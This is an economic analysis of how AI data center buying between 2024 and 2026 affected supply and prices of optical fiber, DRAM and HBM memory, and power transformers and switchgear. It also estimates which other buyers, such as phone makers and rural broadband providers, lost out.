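The data center share depends heavily on how much demand the war added. If Russia's figure is right and Ukraine added half as much again, data centers would account for 43–49% of the growth in these three groups' demand between 2024 and 2026. If the war added only 8 million km, close to a full year at the peak rate of recorded exports, their share would be about 90%. The most reasonable guess seems to be about half or somewhat more, though the true share could be much higher.

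### Why prices jumped when they did

A buyer's share of new demand can differ from its share of the price rise. Russia must have used most of its 2025 fiber by November, when CRU's index was only 13% above its low. The index then nearly tripled in four months. One possible reason for the delay is that stocks had been covering the gap between demand and production. The research firm TrendForce estimates that inventories fell from four months of supply in 2024 to one month in 2026. At the 2025 rate of consumption, three months of supply is about 140 million km, more than Russia and data centers added to demand that year. Once stocks were low and preform plants were running near capacity, each new order raised the price much more than it would have in 2024.

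On that reading, drones used up much of the spare fiber supply and data center demand grew when little was left, so one side can attribute most of the price increase to drones and the other can attribute most of it to data centers.

The known increase in demand still looks too small to explain a tripling of the price. The extra 84 million km in 2025 was about 15% of world consumption. China Mobile ordered 30% less fiber when its price rose by 90%. If price were the only reason, that would mean a demand elasticity of about 0.55. If output had been fixed and all buyers had been equally flexible, a 15% increase in demand would have raised prices by a little under 30%. Other buyers may be much less flexible, which would make the price rise larger. Some were also stocking up. Hengtong describes customers who prepaid to reserve production, and others who waited for prices to fall and then faced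 higher quotes and longer delays. Reserved production also leaves less fiber for the spot market, where CRU measures prices.

TrendForce's forecast for 2026 also suggests that AI is only part of the explanation. It expects a world shortfall of 180 million km, according to 金融界's *光纤现货报价倍数攀升，数据中心需求旺盛机构预计短缺持续至2028年* (2026). If data centers bought no fiber and nobody else changed their orders, the shortfall would still be 60 to 80 million km. Buyers would probably drop some of those orders if prices rose, so the 180 million km seems to reflect how much fiber they asked for more than how much they needed.

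Raw material shortages and government programs added to the pressure on prices. Patidar mentions disruptions to supplies of germanium and helium in India, where manufacturers were also expecting orders from BharatNet, a huge rural broadband program. Analysts cited by GMT8 Press blame export restrictions for the scarcity of germanium. The long slump before 2025 also contributed by discouraging investment and leaving some preform plants idle.

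AI demand was still straining fiber supply at the end of 2026. On December 1, Yangtze Optical Fibre and Cable, one of the world's largest producers, told investors that supplies of new types of fiber for AI data centers were tight and that its factories were running at high utilization (陈, 2026, *两连板后续涨！1300亿市值长飞光纤最新回应*). Its profit for the first nine months of the year was about 6.1 billion yuan, 13 times that of the same period in 2025. The company also warned that future data center spending was uncertain.

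### What happened to broadband providers

Hyperscalers could reserve fiber directly from the manufacturer. In January 2026 the American glassmaker Corning signed a contract to supply Meta with $6 billion of cable. Its chief executive, Wendell Weeks, said hyperscalers would probably become its largest customers the following year. He also told CNBC that the world had enough fiber to meet demand, but CRU's index more than doubled over the next two months.

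Smaller internet companies were already having trouble getting fiber. 404 Media reports that the North Carolina provider Brightspeed warned of shortages in January. Two other American providers told the trade publication Broadband Breakfast that their fiber orders had unexpectedly fallen through. Mike Romano, who runs the rural broadband association NTCA, described delivery delays and worries about getting any fiber at all. These are only a few accounts, and nobody has published a count of canceled orders.

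The evidence is stronger on why rural projects in particular have to wait. The federal BEAD program has $42.45 billion to extend broadband to places without good service, and 44 states and territories had signed award agreements by April 2026, according to Hengtong (2026). Its projects need fiber that meets "Build America, Buy America" rules on domestic production. Balla reports in *Key takeaways and trends from the OFC 2026 conference* that manufacturers had largely sold out of this fiber for 2026 and that waits exceeded 50 weeks. Some cable makers had put BEAD projects behind data centers, which accept price increases that telecom customers resist.

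The rules cause some of that delay, since Balla found much shorter waits for fiber that doesn't comply. American cable makers can import bare fiber from India, Japan or China and sell the finished cable to a data center, but a BEAD project can't use that cable. If data centers bought less, the few domestic factories would have more to sell to rural providers, but the providers would still be limited to those factories.

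A buyer's size and money seem to matter more for getting fiber than what the fiber is for. AT&T is a telecom company too, but in September 2026 it signed its own deal with Corning for more than $3 billion of fiber, according to *AT&T shores up $3bn fiber supplies with Corning* (Blackman, 2026). In Russia, the state-linked operator TransTeleCom had enough cable in stock for its projects in the first half of 2026 and was considering a change of supplier.

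A provider that gets fiber also needs the equipment that sends light through it. RETN, an international network operator, published a white paper on this equipment on November 9, 2026. EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026) reports that prices had risen by about half since the start of the year and that equipment which used to arrive in about three months now usually takes 12 to 15, and sometimes at least a year and a half. RETN buys this equipment and sells network capacity, so it knows the market but also has an interest in explaining higher costs to its customers.

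Besides AI, RETN blames shortages of materials and skilled workers, limited energy supplies, geopolitical tension and transport problems, according to IT之家's *AI热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半* (2026). Some operators had put off upgrading their networks to save money, and now have to buy while prices are high and deliveries are slow.

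## Memory chips: how AI processors displaced other uses

Data centers and armies were both large new buyers of optical fiber, so it is hard to say which drove up the price. Drone warfare did not create similar demand for memory, so AI's effect there should be easier to see. By the end of 2026, ordinary DRAM cost large customers more than five times as much as it had in mid-2025. Other explanations for the increase mostly concern the memory makers' own decisions and their customers' fear of running out.

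### Why HBM uses so much silicon

A memory factory makes hundreds of identical DRAM chips on each silicon wafer, cuts the wafer up and packages the chips. Most new PCs and servers use a type called DDR5. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the manufacturer stacks eight or twelve DRAM chips on a base chip and connects them with thousands of vertical wires through the silicon. The processor can read from the whole stack over a very wide connection.

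The wires, and the circuits that serve them, take up space that could have held memory cells. An HBM chip must therefore be bigger than a DDR5 chip with the same capacity, and a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Stacking adds another risk, because one chip that bonds badly can ruin the whole stack. If HBM needed twice the area per gigabyte and each of 12 layers had a 97% chance of bonding properly, only about 69% of the stacks would work, and each working gigabyte would use about 2.9 times as much wafer area as DDR5.

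Those inputs are illustrative, but the result is close to what Micron reports. Published ratios range from two to four. In Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, gave a "3-to-1 trade ratio with DDR5". By June 2026 Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's operations, put it at more than three, according to S&P Global. Micron makes both HBM and DDR5, so three is probably the best figure for 2025. It is probably a little low for HBM4, the newest generation, which has twice as many data connections as the one before.

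*Rampant AI Demand for Memory Is Fueling a Growing Chip Crisis* (Mochizuki, 2026) compares the 13.4 terabytes of memory in a rack of 72 Nvidia processors to the memory in a thousand high-end phones. If a gigabyte of the rack's memory takes three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of phone memory, the same wafers could have supplied more than three thousand phones.

### What four more wafers in a hundred do

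TrendForce estimated that HBM took 19% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2025 and would take 23% in 2026, according to Mochizuki. The table shows how these shares affect the output of every 100 wafers. One unit is the memory on one wafer of ordinary DRAM.

| Per 100 DRAM wafers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers used for HBM | 19 | 23 |
| HBM produced | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary DRAM produced | 81 | 77 |
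| All DRAM produced | 87.3 | 84.7 |

The four extra wafers produce 1.3 units of HBM but would otherwise have produced 4 units of ordinary DRAM, about 5% of other buyers' supply. The supply of ordinary DRAM probably still grew in 2026, because newer production methods fit more memory on each wafer. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026. Ordinary DRAM supply would then grow by about 18%, compared with 24% if HBM's share of wafers had stayed the same.

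This loss is much too small to explain the rise in prices. With a demand elasticity of 0.4, a 5% loss of supply raises prices by about 12%. Even if memory makers stopped producing HBM, ordinary supply would grow by only 30%.

Most of the pressure must therefore come from data centers buying ordinary DRAM. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) reports that cloud companies extended their orders from AI servers to general-purpose servers, which they need more of as customers use AI models. Their new orders for standard server memory modules (RDIMMs) of many sizes drove up the price of ordinary DRAM. CSIS cites estimates that data centers will use 50% to 70% of all memory chips produced in 2026.

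Ordinary DRAM has begun to compete with HBM for wafers. A wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of HBM as of DDR5, so HBM has to sell for more than three times as much per gigabyte to bring in more money per wafer. HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that TrendForce expected the ratio to fall to between one and two by the end of 2026, and that some suppliers were moving capacity back to DDR5. HBM buyers then had to pay more to keep their share.

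### Prices quarter by quarter

TrendForce tracks the contract prices of "conventional" DRAM, meaning everything except HBM. In late October 2025 it raised its forecast for that quarter's price increase from 8–13% to 18–23%, citing larger orders from cloud companies (*Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices*, 2025). Even the revised forecast was far too low; SemiMedia later reported a TrendForce estimate of 45–50%.

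The index in the table multiplies the midpoints of the increases, so it is only a rough guide to the price level.

| Quarter | Change in conventional DRAM contract price | Index (July–September 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | about 150 |
| January–March 2026 | +90–95% | about 285 |
| April–June 2026 | roughly +50%, inferred from revenue | about 425 |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | about 490 |
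| October–December 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | about 555 |

The April–June figure is an estimate based on industry revenue. According to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), the world's DRAM makers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The 24.5% rise implies revenue of about $155 billion in the second quarter, 2.9 times the $53.6 billion of late 2025. First-quarter price increases account for a factor of about 1.9, so if the quantity sold hardly changed, prices must have risen by about another 50% in the second quarter. The increase for conventional DRAM was probably larger, because revenue includes HBM, and Micron had fixed its 2026 HBM prices in advance.

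IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that memory costs rose about 350% in a year, to about 4.5 times their earlier level. Total DRAM revenue in the third quarter was about 4.7 times its level a year earlier. If shipments grew by 20%, the average price, including HBM, was nearly four times as high.

Retail prices at first rose faster than contract prices. In Tokyo's electronics district, a 32-gigabyte set of DDR5 memory went from about 17,000 yen in mid-October 2025 to more than 47,000 yen within weeks, according to Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis*. Distributors in Shenzhen who had once held quotes for a month began issuing quotes that expired within a day, and sometimes within an hour.

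NAND prices have also risen, and TrendForce expects them to rise another 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026, more than conventional DRAM prices. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) attributes this mostly to demand for data center storage drives. TrendForce expects that demand, measured in capacity, to grow by more than 80% in 2026, and most of the extra supply already has a buyer.

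### Slower price increases without more chips

Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in the Taiwanese trade newspaper Digitimes that the DRAM shortage was getting worse, even though prices were rising by 10–15% a quarter instead of 90%. Manufacturers were restricting shipments, and industry sources expected supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30% to 50% for the next two to three quarters.

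TrendForce instead expects the industry's total shipments to grow as suppliers expand and adopt newer production methods. Both could be right if Han's sources were describing what was left for customers without large contracts. A fall of 30–50% in total output seems very unlikely when manufacturers are running their factories at full capacity and earning record profits. Micron's accounts for June to August 2026 fit this reading. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that the unit serving phone and PC makers was the only one to ship less memory than in the previous quarter.

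Prices are also rising more slowly for reasons other than extra supply. TrendForce gives two, according to Evertiq: price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of the volume that customers buy, and PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay. If prices under the ceilings didn't move at all, an average increase of 10–15% would mean an increase of about 20–30% for buyers without such agreements, who might still get fewer chips.

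### Phones, PCs, cars and network equipment

Phone makers have lost the most sales. IDC counted 255.3 million smartphones shipped in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier and the steepest fall it has recorded for any quarter. In December 2025, its pessimistic scenario for all of 2026 was a 5.2% fall. The research firm Omdia counted 254.7 million, down 20% and the lowest third-quarter total since 2013, according to Semiconductor Today's *Smartphone shipments fall 20% year-on-year in Q3*.

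The losses fell mainly on makers of cheaper phones. In Omdia's figures, Apple's shipments held steady and Samsung's fell by 5%, while Xiaomi's fell by 29% and OPPO's by 39%. The cost of parts explains much of this difference. If a cheap phone has $100 of parts, including $10 of memory, a 350% rise in the cost of memory brings the total to $135, a third of which is memory. The research firm Counterpoint expected a similar change, with memory rising from 10% of the cost of a low-end phone in early 2025 to as much as 30%. The maker can raise the price, install less memory or stop selling the phone.

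Some of the fall may have other causes. IDC mentions that other critical parts are also expensive, and many people are keeping their old phones for longer. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) puts the fall in China at 15.4%, which implies about 24% elsewhere, and Huawei's Chinese sales grew by 17.3%. Memory still seems the most likely main cause, because brands with secure supplies and expensive phones lost much less than the others.

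The evidence that PC prices have risen is stronger than the evidence that sales have fallen. Dell expected to raise its prices by 15–20% going into 2026. The average selling price at Falcon Northwest, which builds custom PCs, rose by $1,500 over 2025 to about $8,000. According to CSIS, Apple held off raising prices until June 2026, when its chief executive, Tim Cook, explained the increases by calling the situation "unsustainable". Apple has also argued for limited use of Chinese memory chips, which American restrictions make difficult. Some PC brands now put smaller storage drives in their mainstream models. In IDC's scenarios for 2026, PC shipments fall by 4.9% to 8.9%, and TrendForce reported in October that memory costs were hurting notebook sales. But the retailer Best Buy has said that customers still seem willing to buy.

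Carmakers have faced warnings and higher memory costs, but there is less sign that they have lost sales. Counterpoint saw panic buying among carmakers by February 2026. Elon Musk said Tesla would have to choose between hitting a "chip wall" and building its own memory factory. Carmakers will be more exposed to memory prices and shortages if they succeed with self-driving. Micron expects highly automated cars to carry more than 200 gigabytes of memory, about ten times as much as cars with today's driver-assistance systems.

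The memory shortage has affected makers of network equipment mainly by reducing their profits. Cisco blamed memory costs for a weak profit forecast in February 2026, and the forecast caused its largest share price fall in nearly four years. Ericsson reported that the shortage had made its mobile base stations more expensive to build. Home routers and televisions use older kinds of DRAM, which the largest manufacturers are giving up, so their makers now rely heavily on Taiwanese suppliers. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that most of the new demand for these chips comes from makers of storage drives, which also need some DRAM. Router makers can therefore lose supply to data centers both when the largest manufacturers stop making older DRAM and when drive makers buy from the smaller ones.

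Small memory suppliers are benefiting as AI processors displace other uses of memory chips. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue grew by 60% at Nanya and 49% at Winbond, compared with 10% at Micron. One customer asked Winbond, which has about 1% of the DRAM market, for a six-year contract.

### Who the contracts protect

In October 2025 Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told Micron that they would take as much memory as it could deliver, whatever the price, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Chinese internet companies sent executives to South Korea to lobby for chips. Buyers who will accept any price have a demand elasticity near zero, so other buyers have to make almost all of the adjustment.

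The hyperscalers have since gained considerable protection from the price increases. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reported in July that several American cloud companies had signed agreements that stop suppliers from raising their prices. If TrendForce's forecasts for the rest of the year are right, the market price will end 2026 about 24–36% above the spring 2026 ceiling in Micron's largest agreements, so a customer at the ceiling will pay roughly a fifth to a quarter less than the market price.

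The price ceiling is still about four times the mid-2025 price. Even at the minimum prices, Micron would receive about $100 billion from 14 of its first 16 agreements. So if memory prices crash, the hyperscalers will overpay.

Micron had 26 agreements by the end of September 2026, some lasting until 2031, with about $150 billion in remaining commitments, according to 华尔街见闻's *美光电话会* (2026), a report on its earnings call. Customers had already committed to buying more than 75% of its 2027 output, and most of its negotiations had moved on to 2028. If data centers want another 5% of the 2027 output and committed customers give up none of their share, buyers of the remaining quarter have to cut their purchases by 20%.

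In the third quarter of 2026, North American cloud companies ordered server modules on top of the long-term agreements they had already signed. TrendForce identifies these extra orders as the main reason contract prices rose that quarter.

Chip suppliers have been giving smaller buyers shorter commitments. A manager at a laptop maker told Mochizuki that Samsung had begun reviewing its supply contracts about every quarter instead of once a year. Smaller customers such as weapons makers, which often need old types of chip in small quantities, have even less to offer a supplier.

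Micron's operating margins, taken from Tom's Hardware and shown in the first two columns of figures in the table, give some idea of how much different buyers pay. The last column shows the price increase that would produce the change in margin if the cost of making and selling the chips had stayed the same.

| Micron unit | Margin, June–August 2025 | Margin, June–August 2026 | Implied price, as a multiple of 2025 |
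|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud memory, including HBM | 48% | 76% | 2.2 |
| Other data center products | 25% | 85% | 5.0 |
| Phones and PCs | 29% | 88% | 5.9 |
| Cars and embedded devices | 20% | 79% | 3.8 |

The multiples are crude because costs per gigabyte usually fall, each business unit sells a changing mix of products, and HBM has its own yearly prices and higher production costs. But the gap between cloud customers and phone and PC makers is probably too large to be just an accident of accounting. AI companies seem to have displaced other buyers partly by committing early and in bulk, rather than simply by paying more, and to have ended up with a smaller price increase than those buyers.

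### AI builders raise their own costs

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (August 2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND memory will account for 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. These shares presumably include the memory inside the processors and servers they buy.

The estimate for 2026 is high but possible. It would be about $340–350 billion of the spending Fitzgerald expected from four hyperscalers. DRAM revenue was about that much in the second and third quarters alone, and the full-year total will be much larger, even without NAND.

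The 2027 estimate, which gives memory a 68% share, is harder to believe. TrendForce expects the cloud companies' total spending to grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. If 2025 spending is 100, the total rises to 198 and then 297. Memory would rise from 93 in 2026 to 202 in 2027, while spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from 105 to 95. That is 32% of the 2027 total, and in Van Nieuwerburgh's campus the building and power alone cost that share. Memory could reach 68% only if its prices were far above those in his costing, or if cloud companies bought memory long before they had somewhere to put it.

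Amazon's $20 billion budget increase for memory costs suggests that the mechanism behind the 2027 figure is real, even if the figure is much too high. Buyers who use more than half of a product pay for most of any price increase that their orders cause. Suppose data centers use 60 of every 100 units of memory, and buying 5 more raises the price by 10%. Their 65 units now cost as much as 71.5 did at the old price, so the 5 extra units add as much to the bill as 11.5 units would have before. No single company has much reason to hold back, since its rivals would share the benefit of lower prices. The price ceilings in long-term agreements soften the effect, which is one reason the hyperscalers wanted them.

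### Slump, restraint and stockpiling

The timing of the rise in memory prices fits the cloud companies' orders much better than it fits the slump of 2022 and 2023, when memory makers cut investment. TrendForce data in Reuters show that DRAM suppliers held 13 to 17 weeks of stock in late 2024, so the industry entered 2025 with plenty of chips. Stocks fell to between three and eight weeks in July 2025, and two to four weeks in October. The investment cuts are still the strongest argument against blaming AI, because they limited what memory makers could produce in 2025. They help to explain why prices had to rise so far once the stocks had gone.

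Manufacturers also caused part of the shortage by giving up older products. In 2024 and 2025 Samsung and Micron told customers that they would stop making DDR4, the generation before DDR5, partly because Chinese competitors had made it less profitable. This coincided with a wave of PC and server replacements and better phone sales than expected. DDR4 was the scarcest type on the spot market in October 2025, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025). Some of the early price rise would probably have happened without AI, although the appeal of HBM was another reason to drop DDR4. Samsung later decided to make DDR4 for longer than it had planned.

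It is harder to tell how much the three big producers are holding back on purpose. One memory executive told Reuters that manufacturers were wary of building factories that might end up idle. Micron promised in December 2025 to be "disciplined" with its investment, and it now plans to return all its excess cash to shareholders over time. But it has also moved up the opening of its first new Idaho factory and plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, more than the $20 billion it had planned for all of fiscal 2026. Micron blames slow construction, permits and a lack of skilled workers. Deliberate restraint and these obstacles could both be limiting supply. The producers' caution in 2023 and 2024 mattered more than their decisions in 2026, which could not have added much supply that year.

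Stockpiling made the shortage worse. Sellers on the spot market held back chips in the autumn of 2025 because they expected prices to rise, and one trader in Beijing had hoarded 20,000 units. The head of Falcon Northwest said Micron set off a "stampede" when it announced the end of its Crucial consumer brand.

The size of the shortage also suggests that people were buying more than they needed. In February 2026 GF Securities estimated that demand for DRAM exceeded supply by only 4%. By then contract prices were on course to reach nearly three times their mid-2025 level. For a 4% gap to cause that increase on its own, the demand elasticity would have to be about 0.04, slightly below the 0.05 that Berry and colleagues found for staple foods. Demand for laptops and phones seems unlikely to be that insensitive to price, because people can easily put off replacing them. GF's estimate left out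 the low stocks in some industries, so the true gap was probably wider, and buyers trying to rebuild those stocks would have widened it further.

But most of the stockpiling was a reaction to AI demand, or to forecasts of it. PC makers are still buying aggressively despite weak sales because they expect suppliers to move more capacity to servers in 2027. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* describes phone brands that have comfortable stocks but keep buying their contracted volumes to get priority the following year.

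The phone market is also the best evidence that the shortage has a particular cause. Phone makers are among the largest buyers of memory, and their shipments have just fallen by a fifth. In earlier cycles that would probably have brought memory prices down, but in 2026 memory manufacturers moved the capacity to servers, and the price of phone memory kept rising. AI therefore looks like the main cause of the price increase since late 2025, with old investment decisions and stockpiling making it larger. The stockpiles could also make the market look weaker than it is later on. Some phone makers raised their production plans in the third quarter because they expected parts to become scarcer, and IDC warns that they may end up with unsold phones. If they do, they will cut their memory orders for a while, whatever the hyperscalers are doing.

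## Transformers, gas turbines and backup generators

Memory prices rose sharply within months of the cloud companies' large orders, but transformers were already scarce in 2021, when data centers were minor customers. AI therefore can't have started the transformer shortage, though it may be why the shortage has lasted. Data center builders now compete with power companies for several kinds of electrical equipment. They have also joined the queue for gas turbines, which share parts with jet and naval engines.

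### How to make a transformer

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. It has two coils of wire, called windings, around a steel core. Current in the first coil magnetizes the core. Because the current keeps reversing, the magnetism does too, and this changing magnetism drives a current in the second coil. If the second coil has ten times as many turns as the first, its voltage is ten times as high. Power lines lose less energy at high voltage, so electricity passes through several transformers between a power plant and a building.

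Generator step-up transformers raise the voltage at the power plant. Power transformers, usually in substations, link high-voltage lines to one another and to local networks. Distribution transformers lower the voltage again near the customer. Small ones hang on poles, and larger, pad-mounted ones stand on concrete slabs. Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske report in *Transformer troubles* that distribution transformers make up nearly 98% of American demand by number of units. Power transformers are far fewer, but a large one can weigh more than 100 tons.

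A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel. Mills roll and heat this steel so that its crystals line up with the magnetic field, which cuts the energy lost each time the field reverses. The only US producer is AK Steel, owned by Cleveland-Cliffs, so many transformer makers import the steel or buy half-finished cores abroad.

Labor is just as hard to expand, and manufacturers have named a lack of skilled workers as a key reason for not raising output. Workers build the windings of a large transformer layer by layer from insulated copper, and a small flaw can destroy it at full voltage. The factory then dries the unit, fills it with oil and tests it well above its normal voltage, with pulses that imitate lightning. A unit that fails has to be taken apart, repaired and tested again, which takes up the test hall a second time.

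Until April 2024, makers of distribution transformers also had to guess which steel to plan for. Schwartz explains in *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* that the Department of Energy had proposed an efficiency rule that would have pushed nearly 95% of these transformers to amorphous steel, which needs different production lines. Expanding the old lines in 2023 was therefore a considerable risk. The final rule let about 75% of the market keep the usual steel.

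### Prices and waits

The table shows the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimates for the United States. Most of the waits are averages from its survey in the second quarter of 2025, reported in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. The wait for distribution transformers is Schwartz's 2024 figure for pad-mounted units.

| Type | Demand since 2019 | Price since 2019 | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up | +274% | +45% | 144 weeks |
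| Power | +116% | +77% | 128 weeks |
| Distribution | +30–80% | +78–95% | About 75 weeks |

Demand rose most for step-up transformers, but their price rose least. Buyers also wait longest for them, which fits Carlton's argument that sellers often ration supply by lengthening delivery times.

Some buyers wait much longer than the average. Behr (2025), in *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs*, reported waits of up to four years. In May 2026, pv magazine cited PwC analysts who gave the same figure for high-capacity units. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reports that some orders take more than three years.

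Switchgear, the cabinets of switches and circuit breakers that cut off a faulty part of a network, took an average of 44 weeks to deliver in mid-2025, slightly less than in the previous quarter, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025). RSM's more recent figure of three to five years for transformers and switchgear probably describes the largest equipment. Medium-voltage switchgear costs 50% more than in 2021, and circuit breakers cost 47% more.

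Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage. He offers a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings, and he blames utilities, whose lists of approved suppliers keep other manufacturers out. He earns 12–15% on each sale, so he has a reason to say this. He also counts from drawing approval, while Wood Mackenzie's lead times seem to run from the order. But 14 months is only about 60 weeks, and drawing approval is unlikely to account for all of the difference. Utilities may be waiting longer partly because they buy from familiar suppliers.

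Schwartz found that since 2020, suppliers' margins had roughly quadrupled on power transformers and grown almost fivefold on distribution transformers, reaching about 20% of the unit price. Prices had risen by 70–75%. On a transformer that cost $100 in 2020 and $172 in 2024, the margin grew from between $4 and $9 to about $34. Higher margins therefore account for roughly 35–40% of the price increase, and steel, copper, labor and other costs for the rest.

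### The shortage came before the AI orders

The average wait for transformers more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to figures from Chopra and Boucher. Schwartz reports a steeper rise for power and step-up transformers, to about 150 weeks in 2024. Data centers still made up less than 2% of the American equipment market in 2020. Schwartz attributed the growth in demand to federal laws that subsidized clean energy, chip factories and infrastructure, and to electrification, storm protection and general growth in consumption. In February 2024, Boucher treated AI's effect as a future problem, telling Fortune (2024) that AI could put the industry in "a bigger hole than we're already in".

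A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Demand for power transformers in 2025 was 2.16 times its 2019 level, and Wood Mackenzie's 30% shortfall means that suppliers met about 70% of it, so they delivered about 50% more than buyers had wanted in 2019. Prices rose by 77% over the same period, which implies a supply elasticity of about 0.65. If data centers had tripled their share of the market to 6% by 2024, the extra 4% of demand would have raised prices by about 6%. The true effect was probably larger, because suppliers can't increase output as much in one or two years as in six, but it would have to be more than ten times as large to explain the whole increase.

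Average waits then stopped growing around when hyperscalers' spending took off. Mid-2025 waits for power and step-up transformers were no longer than those Schwartz reported for 2024, and the longest waits were about four years in both August 2025 and May 2026. Although data centers may hardly affect waits, it is more likely that their orders replaced other demand that was easing. Utilities had stocked up on pole-mounted transformers in 2022 and 2023 and then needed fewer. Wood Mackenzie reports that long waits have caused power projects to be delayed or cancelled, and in 2025 Congress began phasing out tax credits for renewable energy. Without AI, waits for large transformers would probably have begun to fall by now.

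### What data centers now make scarce

Data centers could make up as much as 40% of the American market by 2030 if manufacturers expand quickly, according to a widely repeated Wood Mackenzie forecast cited by the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities. Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) reports that data centers may buy $65 billion of equipment out of a total of $215 billion, or 30%.

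News reports also disagree about the starting point. *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B* (Marshall, 2026) gives $20 billion, while Bloomberg's corrected article gives $2.6 billion for 2025. In Bernstein's cost breakdown, transformers and backup power supplies make up about 9% of the $35 billion cost of a gigawatt, or $3.2 billion. At that rate, $2.6 billion would equip less than one gigawatt, much less than American builders added in 2025, and $20 billion would equip about six. Wood Mackenzie expects capacity to grow from 24 gigawatts in 2026 to 110 in 2030, or about 21 a year, and this equipment would cost about $68 billion a year. So the $20 billion and $65 billion figures look reasonable.

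Data centers put the most pressure on large pad-mounted transformers and the switchgear between them and the grid. Wood Mackenzie expects hyperscalers to need 9,395 pad-mounted units in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025. It expects their need for medium-voltage switchgear to grow about sixfold over the same period.

Data centers use few distribution transformers compared with the roughly 40 million in the United States that are more than 33 years old. Replacing those over 20 years would take two million a year. But a pole-mounted unit for a few houses might have a capacity of 50 kilovolt-amperes, while a data center's pad-mounted unit often has around 3,000, as much as 60 of the small ones. Data centers therefore compete mainly with factories, shopping centers and vehicle-charging stations, which use similar units, and much less with utilities replacing transformers on suburban streets.

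Data center builders also change the terms of sale. Boucher describes manufacturers demanding 20% more from customers with year-old orders to keep their delivery dates, an increase that hyperscalers are willing to pay. Some developers buy factory slots at a premium before they have settled on a site, according to pv magazine. Slots for projects that never go ahead still make the queue look longer. Among the US data center projects that Wood Mackenzie tracks, those still looking for power total about 600 gigawatts, while those with signed utility agreements total only 183 gigawatts.

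### Who waits

The electrical engineer Yury Dvorkin expects manufacturers to deliver transformers first to whoever pays the highest premium, so a small-town utility would wait behind a data center company (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Dvorkin also said that utilities that do pay the premium pass it on to their customers, who may also face more power cuts (Trapnell, 2026, *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*).

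*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) estimates how much equipment the United States will need each year until 2030, including replacements for old units. It converts this into tons of copper, steel and other materials, and compares those amounts with what manufacturers are likely to get. When materials run short, the model is set up to first supply all types of equipment proportionally, then prioritize grid transformers, followed by equipment for power plants and finally equipment for data centers and car chargers.

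In Yao and Dvorkin's model, shortages begin in 2027 if demand grows moderately. Half of the data center transformers and almost two thirds of the backup power supplies needed that year are not built, but there are enough grid transformers until 2030. If demand grows fast, the shortfall in grid transformers reaches 14.5% in 2030, or 25% if trade disputes cut off 70% of materials from less dependable countries. They warn that grid transformers run short late partly because the model meets demand for them early.

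These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect on utilities if data centers were supplied first. A data center transformer uses 280 tons of copper per gigavolt-ampere of capacity, and a conventional one uses 66, so each gigavolt-ampere for a data center takes as much copper as more than four for the grid. In the 2027 moderate-growth case, filling all of the data centers' missing orders would use enough copper for about 37 gigavolt-amperes of grid transformers, or about 7% of all the equipment the country would need that year. Utilities would notice a loss of that size, but it is far from a collapse in supply.

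The model's use of copper as a limit is doubtful, however. Even the 739 gigavolt-amperes of grid transformers in the fast-growth case for 2030 would need only about 49,000 tons of copper, around 3% of annual US use, and transformer makers could surely outbid some other users for a little more. Yao and Dvorkin used materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity, which manufacturers keep secret. Skilled workers and electrical steel seem more likely to limit production. Copper supply is therefore weak evidence that shortages will start in 2027 specifically.

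Tuddenham reports that data centers could account for up to two thirds of the equipment shortfall. Data centers' own transformers and power supplies can't account for that much in 2030, because all equipment on the customer's side of the grid, including car chargers, makes up 15% of that year's shortfall in the fast-growth case. The two-thirds figure may include the power plants and lines that utilities build to serve data centers, or it may refer to an earlier year.

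Solar and wind projects that can't get step-up transformers in time could become stranded assets, according to pv magazine. Data centers are only part of the problem, because solar and wind developers helped cause the shortage. Data centers that build their own gas plants also need step-up transformers.

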